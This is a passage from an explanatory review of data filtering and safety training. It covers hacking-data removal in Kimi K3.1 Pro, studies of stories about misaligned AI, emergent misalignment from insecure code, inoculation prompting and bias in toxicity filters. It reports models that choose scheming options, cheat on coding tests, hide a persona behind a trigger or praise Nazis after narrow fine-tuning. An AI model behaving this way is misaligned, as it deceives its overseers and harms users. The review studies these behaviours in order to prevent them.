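The advantage grew from about 3 times in the smallest models to 20 times in the largest. Suppression did some damage to the models' knowledge of biology, the closest subject that the researchers wanted to keep. In the largest models, it did less damage than token filtering.

Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and the figure for document filtering, 0.10 million, is about the length of a novel. These amounts seem hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, whose models resisted 300 million tokens. Part of the reason may be that Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which can improve as the model learns their style, whereas answering questions takes knowledge. On medical questions, the model with suppression still scored lower than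 the one with document filtering at the end of a longer attack, though by then it was no further behind than the model with token filtering.

The method is also sensitive to how the optimiser is set up. This algorithm turns gradients into parameter changes and keeps running averages of recent gradients. Glarou and Jaggi gave it separate averages for ordinary and suppression steps. When both kinds of step shared the same averages, loss on biology text in one small model rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57, which effectively ruined the model. Sharing also seemed at first to remove much more medical knowledge, but nearly all of that difference disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning.

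Labelling mistakes do more harm with suppression than with ordinary filtering. If a filter wrongly flags a harmless page, the model misses that page. With suppression, the model may also be trained against the page. Suppression also requires the dangerous documents, so even a model with a clean pretraining corpus could depend for part of its safety on text that isn't in that corpus.

Filtering can evidently work on a large subject too, provided that a classifier can identify the relevant text and the developer can do without it. Glarou and Jaggi removed 20% of their corpus, measured in tokens, to filter out medicine. This also fits poorly with the idea that filtering works because the knowledge appears in few documents.

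### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

The experiments so far used small models and stand-in subjects. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published a comparison from a large commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. This open model is based on Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training so that the open release wouldn't go beyond what freely available models could already do.

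Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during post-training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security tasks in reinforcement learning and to security content in the general data for mid-training, a stage between the main pretraining and post-training. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then compared the released model with a version trained with the security material left in, using its own test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software.

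| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but the model kept most of its improvement over its predecessor, Kimi K3. Without the removal, the improvement was 57.2 points. The removal reduced it by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

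A biology filter can reduce a model's performance to the level of guessing, but Moonshot's hacking filter came nowhere near that. One reason is probably that the filtering came too late, since the new model started from Kimi K3, which already had some hacking skills. The other is that hacking draws on abilities Moonshot wanted to keep. A model that can read a large program, find a mistake in it and write working code has most of the skills needed to exploit the mistake, and a developer can't filter those skills out of a coding assistant. If filtering lasts only when a model can't reconstruct what is missing, hacking is one of the least suitable subjects for it.

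Refusal training, the obvious supplement to removing dangerous knowledge, has a poor record here. According to NIST, the US standards agency, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations when the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies evaluated it.

Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing the most capable open hacking model, a more modest goal than making the model ignorant of hacking. It argues that defenders also benefit from open access, for instance when they check old code that nobody else reviews. Judged by Moonshot's goal, the removal made a difference, at least on the company's own test. The released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek's model, but would have scored above it without the removal.

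## Bad examples that models imitate: stories of misaligned AI and wrong answers

A filter for dangerous knowledge limits what a model can do, but training data also affects what a model tends to do. Harmful text, such as 4chan posts or rewritten web pages, has sometimes helped make models safer. Some bad examples make models less safe because models copy them, sometimes in unrelated situations.

### Stories about AI

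People write a lot about AI systems that lie, scheme and seize power, and much of this writing ends up in pretraining corpora. A model that is later made to act as an AI assistant might treat this writing as a description of how AI assistants behave. Tice and colleagues tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens before post-training.

The researchers trained one model on an unfiltered corpus and another on a corpus with most text about AI removed. For other models, they added synthetic stories to the unfiltered corpus, in forms such as news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction. In some stories, an AI in a high-stakes situation pursues its own goals against the wishes of the people in charge (misaligned behaviour), while in others it behaves well. For models that got stories throughout training, the stories made up about 1% of the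 corpus.

The filter was a crude keyword list. For example, it deleted any document that named HAL 9000 or OpenAI, and any that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". This removed 9.3% of the main corpus, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating other documents.

Each of the 4,174 test questions describes a situation and offers two choices. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either pass on the developers' goals or pass on its own while making the successor look obedient. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 2,671 main questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the 1,503 held-out questions from a textbook. The added stories cover the situations in the main questions but not those in the held-out ones. Tice and colleagues asked every question in eight versions, with the choices in both orders.

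| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions | Main questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned stories added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Misaligned stories in the last 9% only | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Misaligned stories in the last 1% only | 74% | 68% | 46% |
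| Aligned stories added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Aligned stories in the last 9% only | 6% | 4% | 24% |
| Aligned stories in the last 1% only | 1% | 1% | 15% |

Random guessing would produce the misaligned choice half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% is close to chance, as is the 51% for misaligned stories throughout. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to pick the option in a particular position, whichever option was there. Because the researchers tested both orders, this tendency pulls the score towards 50%. Part of the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models may therefore come from difficulty with the format rather than learned misbehaviour.

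The 74% score for late stories means that the model had learned to prefer the misaligned choice and wasn't just guessing. It also preferred that choice on the held-out questions.

The test is still far from real behaviour. Every question has one obviously bad answer, which GPT-5.2 chose less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Tice and colleagues' models were too small to carry out multi-step deception, so the scores measure which choice a model predicts an AI would make.

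Adding aligned stories worked much better than filtering, but lowered general benchmark scores by two to four points. Many of these stories describe a tempting misaligned option and explain why the AI rejected it, so the harmful idea appears with the right response, as in refusal training. General fiction about friendly AI, including classic novels rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion, helped much less. The targeted stories contain more about how an AI should act, but they also resemble the test questions more closely, which probably inflates their measured benefit.

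### A surprise after post-training

After all the models went through the same post-training, the model trained with misaligned stories throughout made misaligned choices 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be the 4chan effect again, in which early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target.

The timing makes this hard to accept as it stands. Models given misaligned stories only late in training were more misaligned than the unfiltered model, at 45% and 46%. The model given misaligned stories throughout had the same stories in the last 9% of its training as one of these late models, plus ten times as many earlier. Yet it was less misaligned than that model both before and after post-training. Its misalignment rate had already fallen sharply at the start of that last 9%, while it was still training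 on misaligned stories. The researchers found no obvious mistake in their set-up that would explain the drop.

Early exposure may help, but this pattern could also be an accident of one training run, because Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, at a cost of about $35,000 each. The evidence that late stories do harm is stronger, because the harm appeared in two separate models and on both sets of questions.

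### Insecure code and bad advice

Wrong answers in training data can do more damage than stories of misaligned AI. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. On open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 20% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for bad behavior that spreads from a narrow set of bad examples to unrelated topics.

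Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One had secure code in the answers. The other had the same insecure code, but users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the insecure code had the strongest effect on GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

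Later researchers got similar results with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their own models on these three datasets. All the models became misaligned, including the one pretrained on stories about aligned AI, and no kind of pretraining text consistently prevented this.

Harmless examples can also cause misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by training models on answers that express odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that training on maths problems with invalid solutions makes a model more prone to "evil" behaviour, and presents training models against their own beliefs as one cause of misalignment. Invalid solutions and buggy code are ordinary errors in training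 data, so developers have a safety reason, as well as the usual one, to care about accuracy.

### Mixing in good data

Most of these experiments used only bad examples, whereas a real dataset mixes a few of them with many good ones. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Their first results were reassuring, since GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code.

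They then asked the same questions with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of the newer GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned. The instruction has nothing to do with security or harm, but it resembles the coding examples.

A dataset of recipes showed the same pattern. In one version, 20% of the recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this version gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

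Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers to the Python version of the questions 0.41% of the time. That is still about ten times its rate on the standard questions, but the absolute risk is small. The bigger worry is that a developer who doesn't know about the bad examples won't know which prompts to test.

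### Characters learned in pretraining

The leading explanation for emergent misalignment is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters, including villains. If an assistant in the fine-tuning data gives bad answers for no good reason, it is likely to be a villain, so training on those answers makes the model more likely to act like a villain as well as to give bad answers.

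*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models before and after such fine-tuning, using sparse autoencoders to identify features in their activations. Fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering one feature at a time raised the misalignment rate of normal models to as much as 62% and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal.

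*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that four unrelated kinds of bad example act on the same small set of directions in a model's activations, which exists before any fine-tuning. When the researchers blocked these directions during fine-tuning, misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without the fine-tuning produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%.

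This is good evidence that the features cause the behaviour, but it doesn't settle how well "villain" describes them. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises such explanations for relying on complicated manipulations of activations with subjective definitions. A simpler result also suggests that the effects of fine-tuning depend heavily on what the model learned in pretraining. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on particular questions before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards.

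### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Training on the same insecure code did much less damage when the users in the examples asked for it for a class. Tan and colleagues turned this into a general method called inoculation prompting. They add an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to each training example, fine-tune as usual, and remove the instruction when people use the model. For insecure code, the instruction can be as blunt as "You are a malicious, evil assistant".

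That one sentence nearly eliminated emergent misalignment in models trained on three datasets: insecure code, odd tastes, and reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task). The models still learned the narrow behaviour. For example, the one trained on insecure code kept writing insecure code.

Tan and colleagues think the method works because the instruction makes the bad answer less surprising. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers −log π(y | x), where x is the request and y the bad answer. With an inoculation prompt p, it lowers −log π(y | p, x) instead. If y is a single choice among several, each training step pushes up its score in proportion to

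1 − π(y | p, x)

Suppose the model would choose the bad answer 1% of the time without the instruction and 80% with it. The push then falls from 0.99 to 0.20 when the instruction is added. The model has less to learn, and what it does learn is tied to the instruction.

Two findings support this account. An instruction that resembled a working one but didn't mention errors in the code had no effect. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), who developed the method independently in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions generally protected better if they drew out more of the bad behaviour before training. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they checked.

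The fifth case doesn't fit so well. None of the instructions got a Qwen base model to cheat on coding tests, yet training with them still reduced cheating. With two of the four instructions, the trained model wrote correct solutions more often than before, although every solution in its training data was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues think the model learned from these examples to follow instructions and write proper code without adopting the cheating.

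Wichers and colleagues also tried the method on toxic text. They fine-tuned a model on 24,000 Reddit replies chosen for being persuasive and toxic, and added instructions to write something mean or harassing. Four of the five instructions made the finished model less abusive than a model that was trained without them and only told to be respectful when tested. The replies also became slightly more persuasive.

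Anthropic's researchers have tested inoculation on a larger scale, in reinforcement learning for real products. It reduced the emergent misalignment that came from reward hacking by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

### Where inoculation fails

Inoculation hides some of the bad behaviour behind a trigger instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues showed this by training GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. When asked for its name in that format, the trained model said it was Hitler 31% of the time.

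The researchers then trained ten copies of the model with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In seven of them, the name appeared at most 1% of the time without the instruction and nearly 100% of the time with it. Some copies also reacted to an instruction to be funny when role-playing, or to one never to adopt an unexpected character. A differently worded inoculation prompt removed the name from every copy, and only instructions very similar to that prompt brought it back.

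The educational examples have a weaker form of the same problem. GPT-4.1 trained on them seems safe on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers are misaligned when the prompt mentions preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o shows almost none of this misalignment.

Anthropic's result may be better because in reinforcement learning a model trains on its own answers, usually with written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested both factors using trivia questions with wrong answers. Under the inoculation prompt, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned if it had trained on another model's wrong answers and 11.6% if it had trained on its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including reasoning in the training data cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. But deleting the reasoning and leaving its empty markers in place still cut the rate to 6.3%, so the reasoning explains only a small part of the improvement.

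The method's success also depends on wording. In a maths experiment on flattery, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave when asked. Inoculation may also protect less well in longer training runs.

Prompting also fails when the model won't obey the instruction. Models with safety training refuse to write hate speech, so asking for it doesn't make the training examples any less surprising. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that they first train only on bad examples. They attach it while the model trains on the mixed data, then remove it. The adapter suppressed hate speech where prompting had failed, and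 it created fewer unexpected triggers than prompting did. Across nine set-ups, though, the results were too uncertain to say how much better adapters are overall.

Another improvement is to leave some clean examples without inoculation prompts. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, used inoculation prompts on most of the training data but not on a clean subset that made up 5% of the total. They paired the clean examples with varied ordinary prompts and repeated them until they filled a quarter of the training run. In all six set-ups, the models behaved badly under ordinary prompts less often than with plain inoculation. They also kept more of what the researchers wanted them to learn.

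### Recognising harm or imitating it

The same harmful text can teach a model to recognise bad behaviour or to copy it, depending largely on which part of the example the model learns to produce. In refusal training, the harmful text is in the request. In preference training, it can be a rejected answer, which training makes less likely. In the insecure-code dataset, it is the assistant's own answer, which training makes more likely.

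Vetter and colleagues tested whether this framing matters. They searched a million web documents for the sources of the villain features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers made from these stories caused emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on the original human-written documents didn't reliably do so.

Tice and colleagues' misaligned stories did more harm than that reasoning would suggest, since they were also documents and not answers. This may be because their characters were AIs. A model told that it is an AI can apply such a story to itself more easily than a story about a human tyrant. The stories were also synthetic and closely matched to the test, so ordinary science fiction may have a weaker effect.

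Context can change what a model learns from a bad answer, even when the answer stays the same. A teacher's request gives the assistant an innocent reason to write insecure code, and an inoculation prompt gives it a less innocent one. SafeLM's rewritten pages include the explanation in the text. The context doesn't have to be innocent as long as it explains the behaviour, but the model may then misbehave in similar contexts.

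Labelling errors matter most in the examples a developer treats as clean. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues deliberately put bad answers into their clean subset, bad behaviour under ordinary prompts rose substantially. Putting clean answers among the inoculated examples made little difference. A developer who is unsure about an item should therefore treat it as bad. These errors were random, however, whereas a real classifier would probably keep missing the same subtle kinds of harm.

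The stage of training matters too, but there is less evidence for this. When harmful text appears early in pretraining, later training has time to teach the right response. The results with 4chan posts and with misaligned stories throughout training are consistent with this. Misaligned stories near the end had a lasting bad effect, but they made up half of the text in the last 1% of training, so that experiment can't separate the effects of timing and concentration.

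### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

Fine-tuning could make a model less safe even if a developer removed every bad answer from the data. Fine-tuning on maths problems weakened SafeLM's refusals, and popular general instruction datasets can do the same to other models. Researchers have started to trace this weakening to individual training examples.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, first looked at what harmless fine-tuning changes inside Llama 3. After fine-tuning, the model's activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but its general tendency to comply had grown.

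To find the examples responsible, they compute a direction for compliance in one layer of the model:

v = average of h(x, compliant answer) − average of h(x, refusal)

Here x is a harmful request and h is the average activation over the words of the answer. They then score each training example by how far it shifts the model along v, and remove the high-scoring examples before fine-tuning. Open-ended questions were the most likely to weaken safety, and the risky answers tended to be long. Toxicity filters such as Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation tool miss these examples because the examples contain nothing toxic.

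Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, compare the changes that different examples would make to a model's parameters. In outline, a training example z gets the score

∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(u)

where u is an unsafe answer and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the prediction loss. A high score means that learning z would also make the model more likely to give the unsafe answer. Lu and colleagues' similarity score K uses the same principle.

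Reddy and colleagues tested the method on Betley's 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples, using models that the insecure code had already made misaligned. They compared the gradients of these examples with those of the models' harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In a Mistral model, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. The signal was much weaker in a Qwen model, where the figure was 60.4%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

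They then scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public post-training dataset, which took about an hour on eight high-end chips. They removed the 20% most similar to unsafe answers. Training on the rest cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22%. This worked better than using a language model to judge which examples to remove, and the models' general abilities mostly stayed the same or improved.

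The removed examples included failed attempts to use software tools, direct coding tasks and arithmetic word problems. Earlier work by He and colleagues found that the harmless examples that did the most damage were often lists, bullet points or maths questions. Fine-tuning on 100 such examples raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 chosen at random.

Most of these items would pass a check for accuracy or toxicity, and finding them requires harmful text. *DataShield* needs harmful requests with both compliant answers and refusals, and Reddy and colleagues took their unsafe answers from the SafeRLHF preference dataset. A developer who deleted all such material would have nothing to compare the harmless examples with.

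## Whose writing toxicity filters delete

Toxicity filters miss harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals, and they also flag text that harms nobody. They flag text by and about some groups more often than others, so filtering can make a corpus less representative as well as less toxic. This is a problem for developers whose data must legally be representative, even if their corpus is large enough to absorb losses spread evenly across groups.

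### Seven filters tested on names

Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed developers' reports on filtering and also ran seven filters of three kinds on raw web text. Two were word lists, which flag any sentence containing a listed word. Three were toxicity classifiers, including the Perspective API and the classifier used to filter Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. The other two were quality filters, which keep documents that resemble a trusted source. One used Wikipedia, and the other used OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

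The researchers drew five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl. Software picked out people's names and matched them to Wikidata, a public database, to find each person's gender and origin. Each sample had about 128,000 mentions of people, and two-thirds of those were of Western men. The paper's "post-colonial" groups include minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

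| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check, a third classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
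| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The percentages are the share of each group's mentions that a filter removed. Under each of the five filters aimed at harm, a group of women lost the largest share. But these figures imply that even the sexual word list, the harshest of the five, lowered women's share of all mentions only from 21.5% to 21.2%. The OpenWebText quality filter, which isn't aimed at harm, raised women's share to 24.7%. A developer worried about representation should probably check the quality filter first.

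Among Western women, the occupation that the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which was presumably intended. Other removals look like accidents. The five most frequent matches on the hate-speech list included "married to" and "of white", and the top five on the sexual list included "dick", which is also a nickname for Richard.

It is harder to tell how much harm the filters removed, because the benchmark has no human labels for which sentences were harmful. The classifiers often disagreed, and Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. Stranisci and Hardmeier also counted how many of the sentences flagged by a word list or classifier survived the quality filters. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of the flagged ones. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones,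 so the flagged share of the corpus was about 1.25 times as large after filtering as before.

In a follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students which of 500 web sentences they would remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters had flagged, including a sentence about how doctors examine warts. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the filters' error rate on ordinary web text is probably lower.

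The follow-up also reports that the sexual word list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates only on sentences that at least one of four filters had already flagged, so the rates don't show how much more often filters flag sentences about transgender people overall. Among these flagged sentences, sexual vocabulary was a more common reason for flagging those about transgender people.

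### A worked example

Suppose a corpus has a million documents, 900,000 by group A and 100,000 by group B. In both groups, 2% of documents are abusive, and a filter catches 80% of the abuse. The filter wrongly flags 1% of group A's harmless documents and 10% of group B's. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents before filtering | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Abusive documents deleted | 14,400 | 1,600 |
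| Harmless documents deleted | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Documents after filtering | 876,780 | 88,600 |
| Share of corpus before | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Share of corpus after | 90.8% | 9.2% |

The filter cuts the abusive share of the corpus from 2% to 0.4%. But it deletes 11.4% of group B's documents and only 2.6% of group A's, although the same share of each group's documents was abusive. About six in seven of group B's deleted documents were harmless. A developer who looked only at the overall figures would see a cleaner corpus that had lost 3.5% of its documents, and would have no reason to suspect this disparity.

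In general, if group B starts with a share s of the corpus, and the filter deletes a fraction r of each group's documents, group B's new share is

s′ = s(1 − r_B) / [ s(1 − r_B) + (1 − s)(1 − r_A) ]

For a small group, this is close to s × (1 − r_B)/(1 − r_A). The proportional loss is therefore about the same whether the group wrote 1% or 0.01% of the corpus, but the smaller group has much less text to spare.

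### What happened to dialect in C4

Measured deletion rates can differ far more than in this example. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) studied C4, the corpus that supplied the clean text in the 4chan experiment. C4's creators had used the same sexual word list as in the benchmark, but they deleted every document that contained a listed word. This removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. If a filter deleted 42% of one group's documents and 6.2% of everyone else's, a group that wrote 10% of the original corpus would have written 6.4% of what remained.

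These figures depend on software, trained on tweets, that guesses a document's dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had native speakers of African American English check C4 documents that the software had assigned to their dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents where the software was least confident, but in only 23% of those where it was most confident. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms and musicians' names, so the 42% partly measures how the word list treats such pages.

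The same weakness affects Deas and colleagues' own main test, in which 13 of 16 newer filters were more likely to remove text in African American English than text in the mainstream variety. Their annotators also judged that 51% of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker, a problem that counting documents would not reveal. Some of those texts came from companies imitating the dialect on social media.

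### Why filters flag harmless text

A word list ignores context. The list used to filter C4 was created to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues found that only 31% of the documents it excluded were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. In a small sample of excluded documents, 22% of those that mentioned the word "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were harmless.

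Classifiers can use context, but they learn from labelled data that contains two biases. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) explain in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. A lot of real abuse also targets minorities, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in correctly labelled toxic examples. A classifier trained on such data may treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

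Detoxifying a model can also make it worse at predicting harmless text about minorities and women. Xu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. One detoxification method multiplied GPT-2's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports a similar pattern when the training data itself was filtered. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models were worse at predicting the sentences about female actors.

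Reclaimed slurs are even harder to classify, because whether they are abusive can depend on who is speaking. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, built test sentences from tweets in which non-binary people used such words without malice. The five models tested did worst on sentences that showed signs of coming from a member of the group the slur targets, with F1 scores of at most 0.24 out of 1. The test is deliberately difficult, since the researchers started from tweets that another classifier had rated highly toxic. A further difficulty for pretraining filters is that web pages often don't identify their authors.

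Giving a model better instructions may not be enough. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems, including WildGuard, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. None reliably agreed with annotators from the communities concerned, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black speakers. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Most of the systems were from 2024, so current models may do better.

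Filters also misclassify objections to abuse as abuse. Someone who replies to a racist claim often repeats part of it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, collected replies of this kind from experts. The Perspective API's toxicity score misclassified 20% of them as hateful, and GPT-4 misclassified 8.9%. Perspective also missed 36.7% of the hateful statements, so raising its threshold to keep the replies would let even more hateful statements through. People who are often the targets of abuse have more reason to quote and condemn it, so this error probably also affects some groups more than others.

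### Separating toxic pages from pages about toxic topics

One remedy is to give the filter a third category. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) classify each web page as safe, topical or toxic for each of five kinds of harm. Topical pages discuss the harm without promoting it, as an article about suicide prevention does, whereas toxic pages promote it, for example by romanticising suicide. A developer can then delete the toxic pages and keep the topical ones.

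Mendu and colleagues estimate that 2.1% of C4 is toxic and 6.8% is topical. A filter that failed to distinguish the two would delete about three useful pages for every harmful one.

The researchers wrote a long prompt for GPT-4o and tested it on 491 pages that two experts had labelled. They then used the prompt to label 3 million pages and trained a smaller model, HarmFormer, on about 250,000 of them. Precision in the table is the share of flagged pages that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic pages that the filter flags.

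| Filter and test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, expert labels | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o prompt, expert labels | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| HarmFormer, GPT-4o labels | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| HarmFormer, GPT-4o labels, hate and violence only | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| HarmFormer, GPT-4o labels, sexual content only | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

HarmFormer scores well overall, but the score measures agreement with GPT-4o, which made mistakes on the expert-labelled pages. The model is weakest on hate and violence, the category most relevant to minorities. There, HarmFormer missed 56% of the pages GPT-4o labelled toxic, and 41% of the pages it flagged weren't toxic according to GPT-4o. Across all categories, most of its false alarms were pages that only reported an incident, the kind of page the topical category was supposed to protect.

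On OpenAI's public moderation test of short texts, HarmFormer found 84% of the toxic items, compared with 55% for Perspective. But 36% of the items it flagged were harmless, compared with 18% for Perspective, so it is the worse choice if the aim is to stop deleting harmless text. Mendu and colleagues also didn't break down the errors by dialect or by the group a page mentions, so it isn't clear whether a third category makes filtering fairer.

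### Training a fair filter on abuse

Correcting a classifier's bias against a word like "gay" requires both harmless and abusive texts that contain the word, all reliably labeled. WildJailbreak pairs harmful requests with harmless lookalikes for much the same reason. The abusive texts a toxicity filter needs attack the people the developer wants to treat fairly, but deleting them as harmful data would leave the filter biased.

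Testing a toxicity filter for fairness also requires abusive text. An auditor can measure false alarms using only harmless text from each group, but a filter can reduce its false alarms simply by flagging less. To check whether it still protects each group, the auditor must also test it on abuse aimed at that group.

Labeling is also hard on the people who do it. Dorn and colleagues recruited six transgender and non-binary annotators so that members of the targeted group would decide what was harmful. The annotators rated sentences containing slurs against people like themselves, once assuming the author belonged to the group and once assuming the author didn't.

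Mendu and colleagues had a language model do the labelling, which spares people most of this work. But the model must be able to recognise abuse, and Longpre and colleagues found that models pretrained on strictly filtered text were worse at this.

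## The EU AI Act's data rules applied to a safety dataset

A developer who keeps abusive messages in a dataset, to teach a chatbot to refuse or to make a toxicity filter fairer, may have to justify keeping them to a regulator. In the European Union, the main rule is Article 10 of the AI Act, which sets quality criteria for training data but doesn't mention harmful content or safety training.

### Who has to follow Article 10, and when

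Article 10 binds the providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies or public bodies that develop these systems and offer them under their own name. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These uses include recruitment and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The recruitment entry covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", as quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026). Most AI systems have no such use. While the European Commission was preparing the law, the estimate was that 85% of systems would face no requirements under it.

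The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force six days earlier. They will now apply to uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, and to high-risk systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

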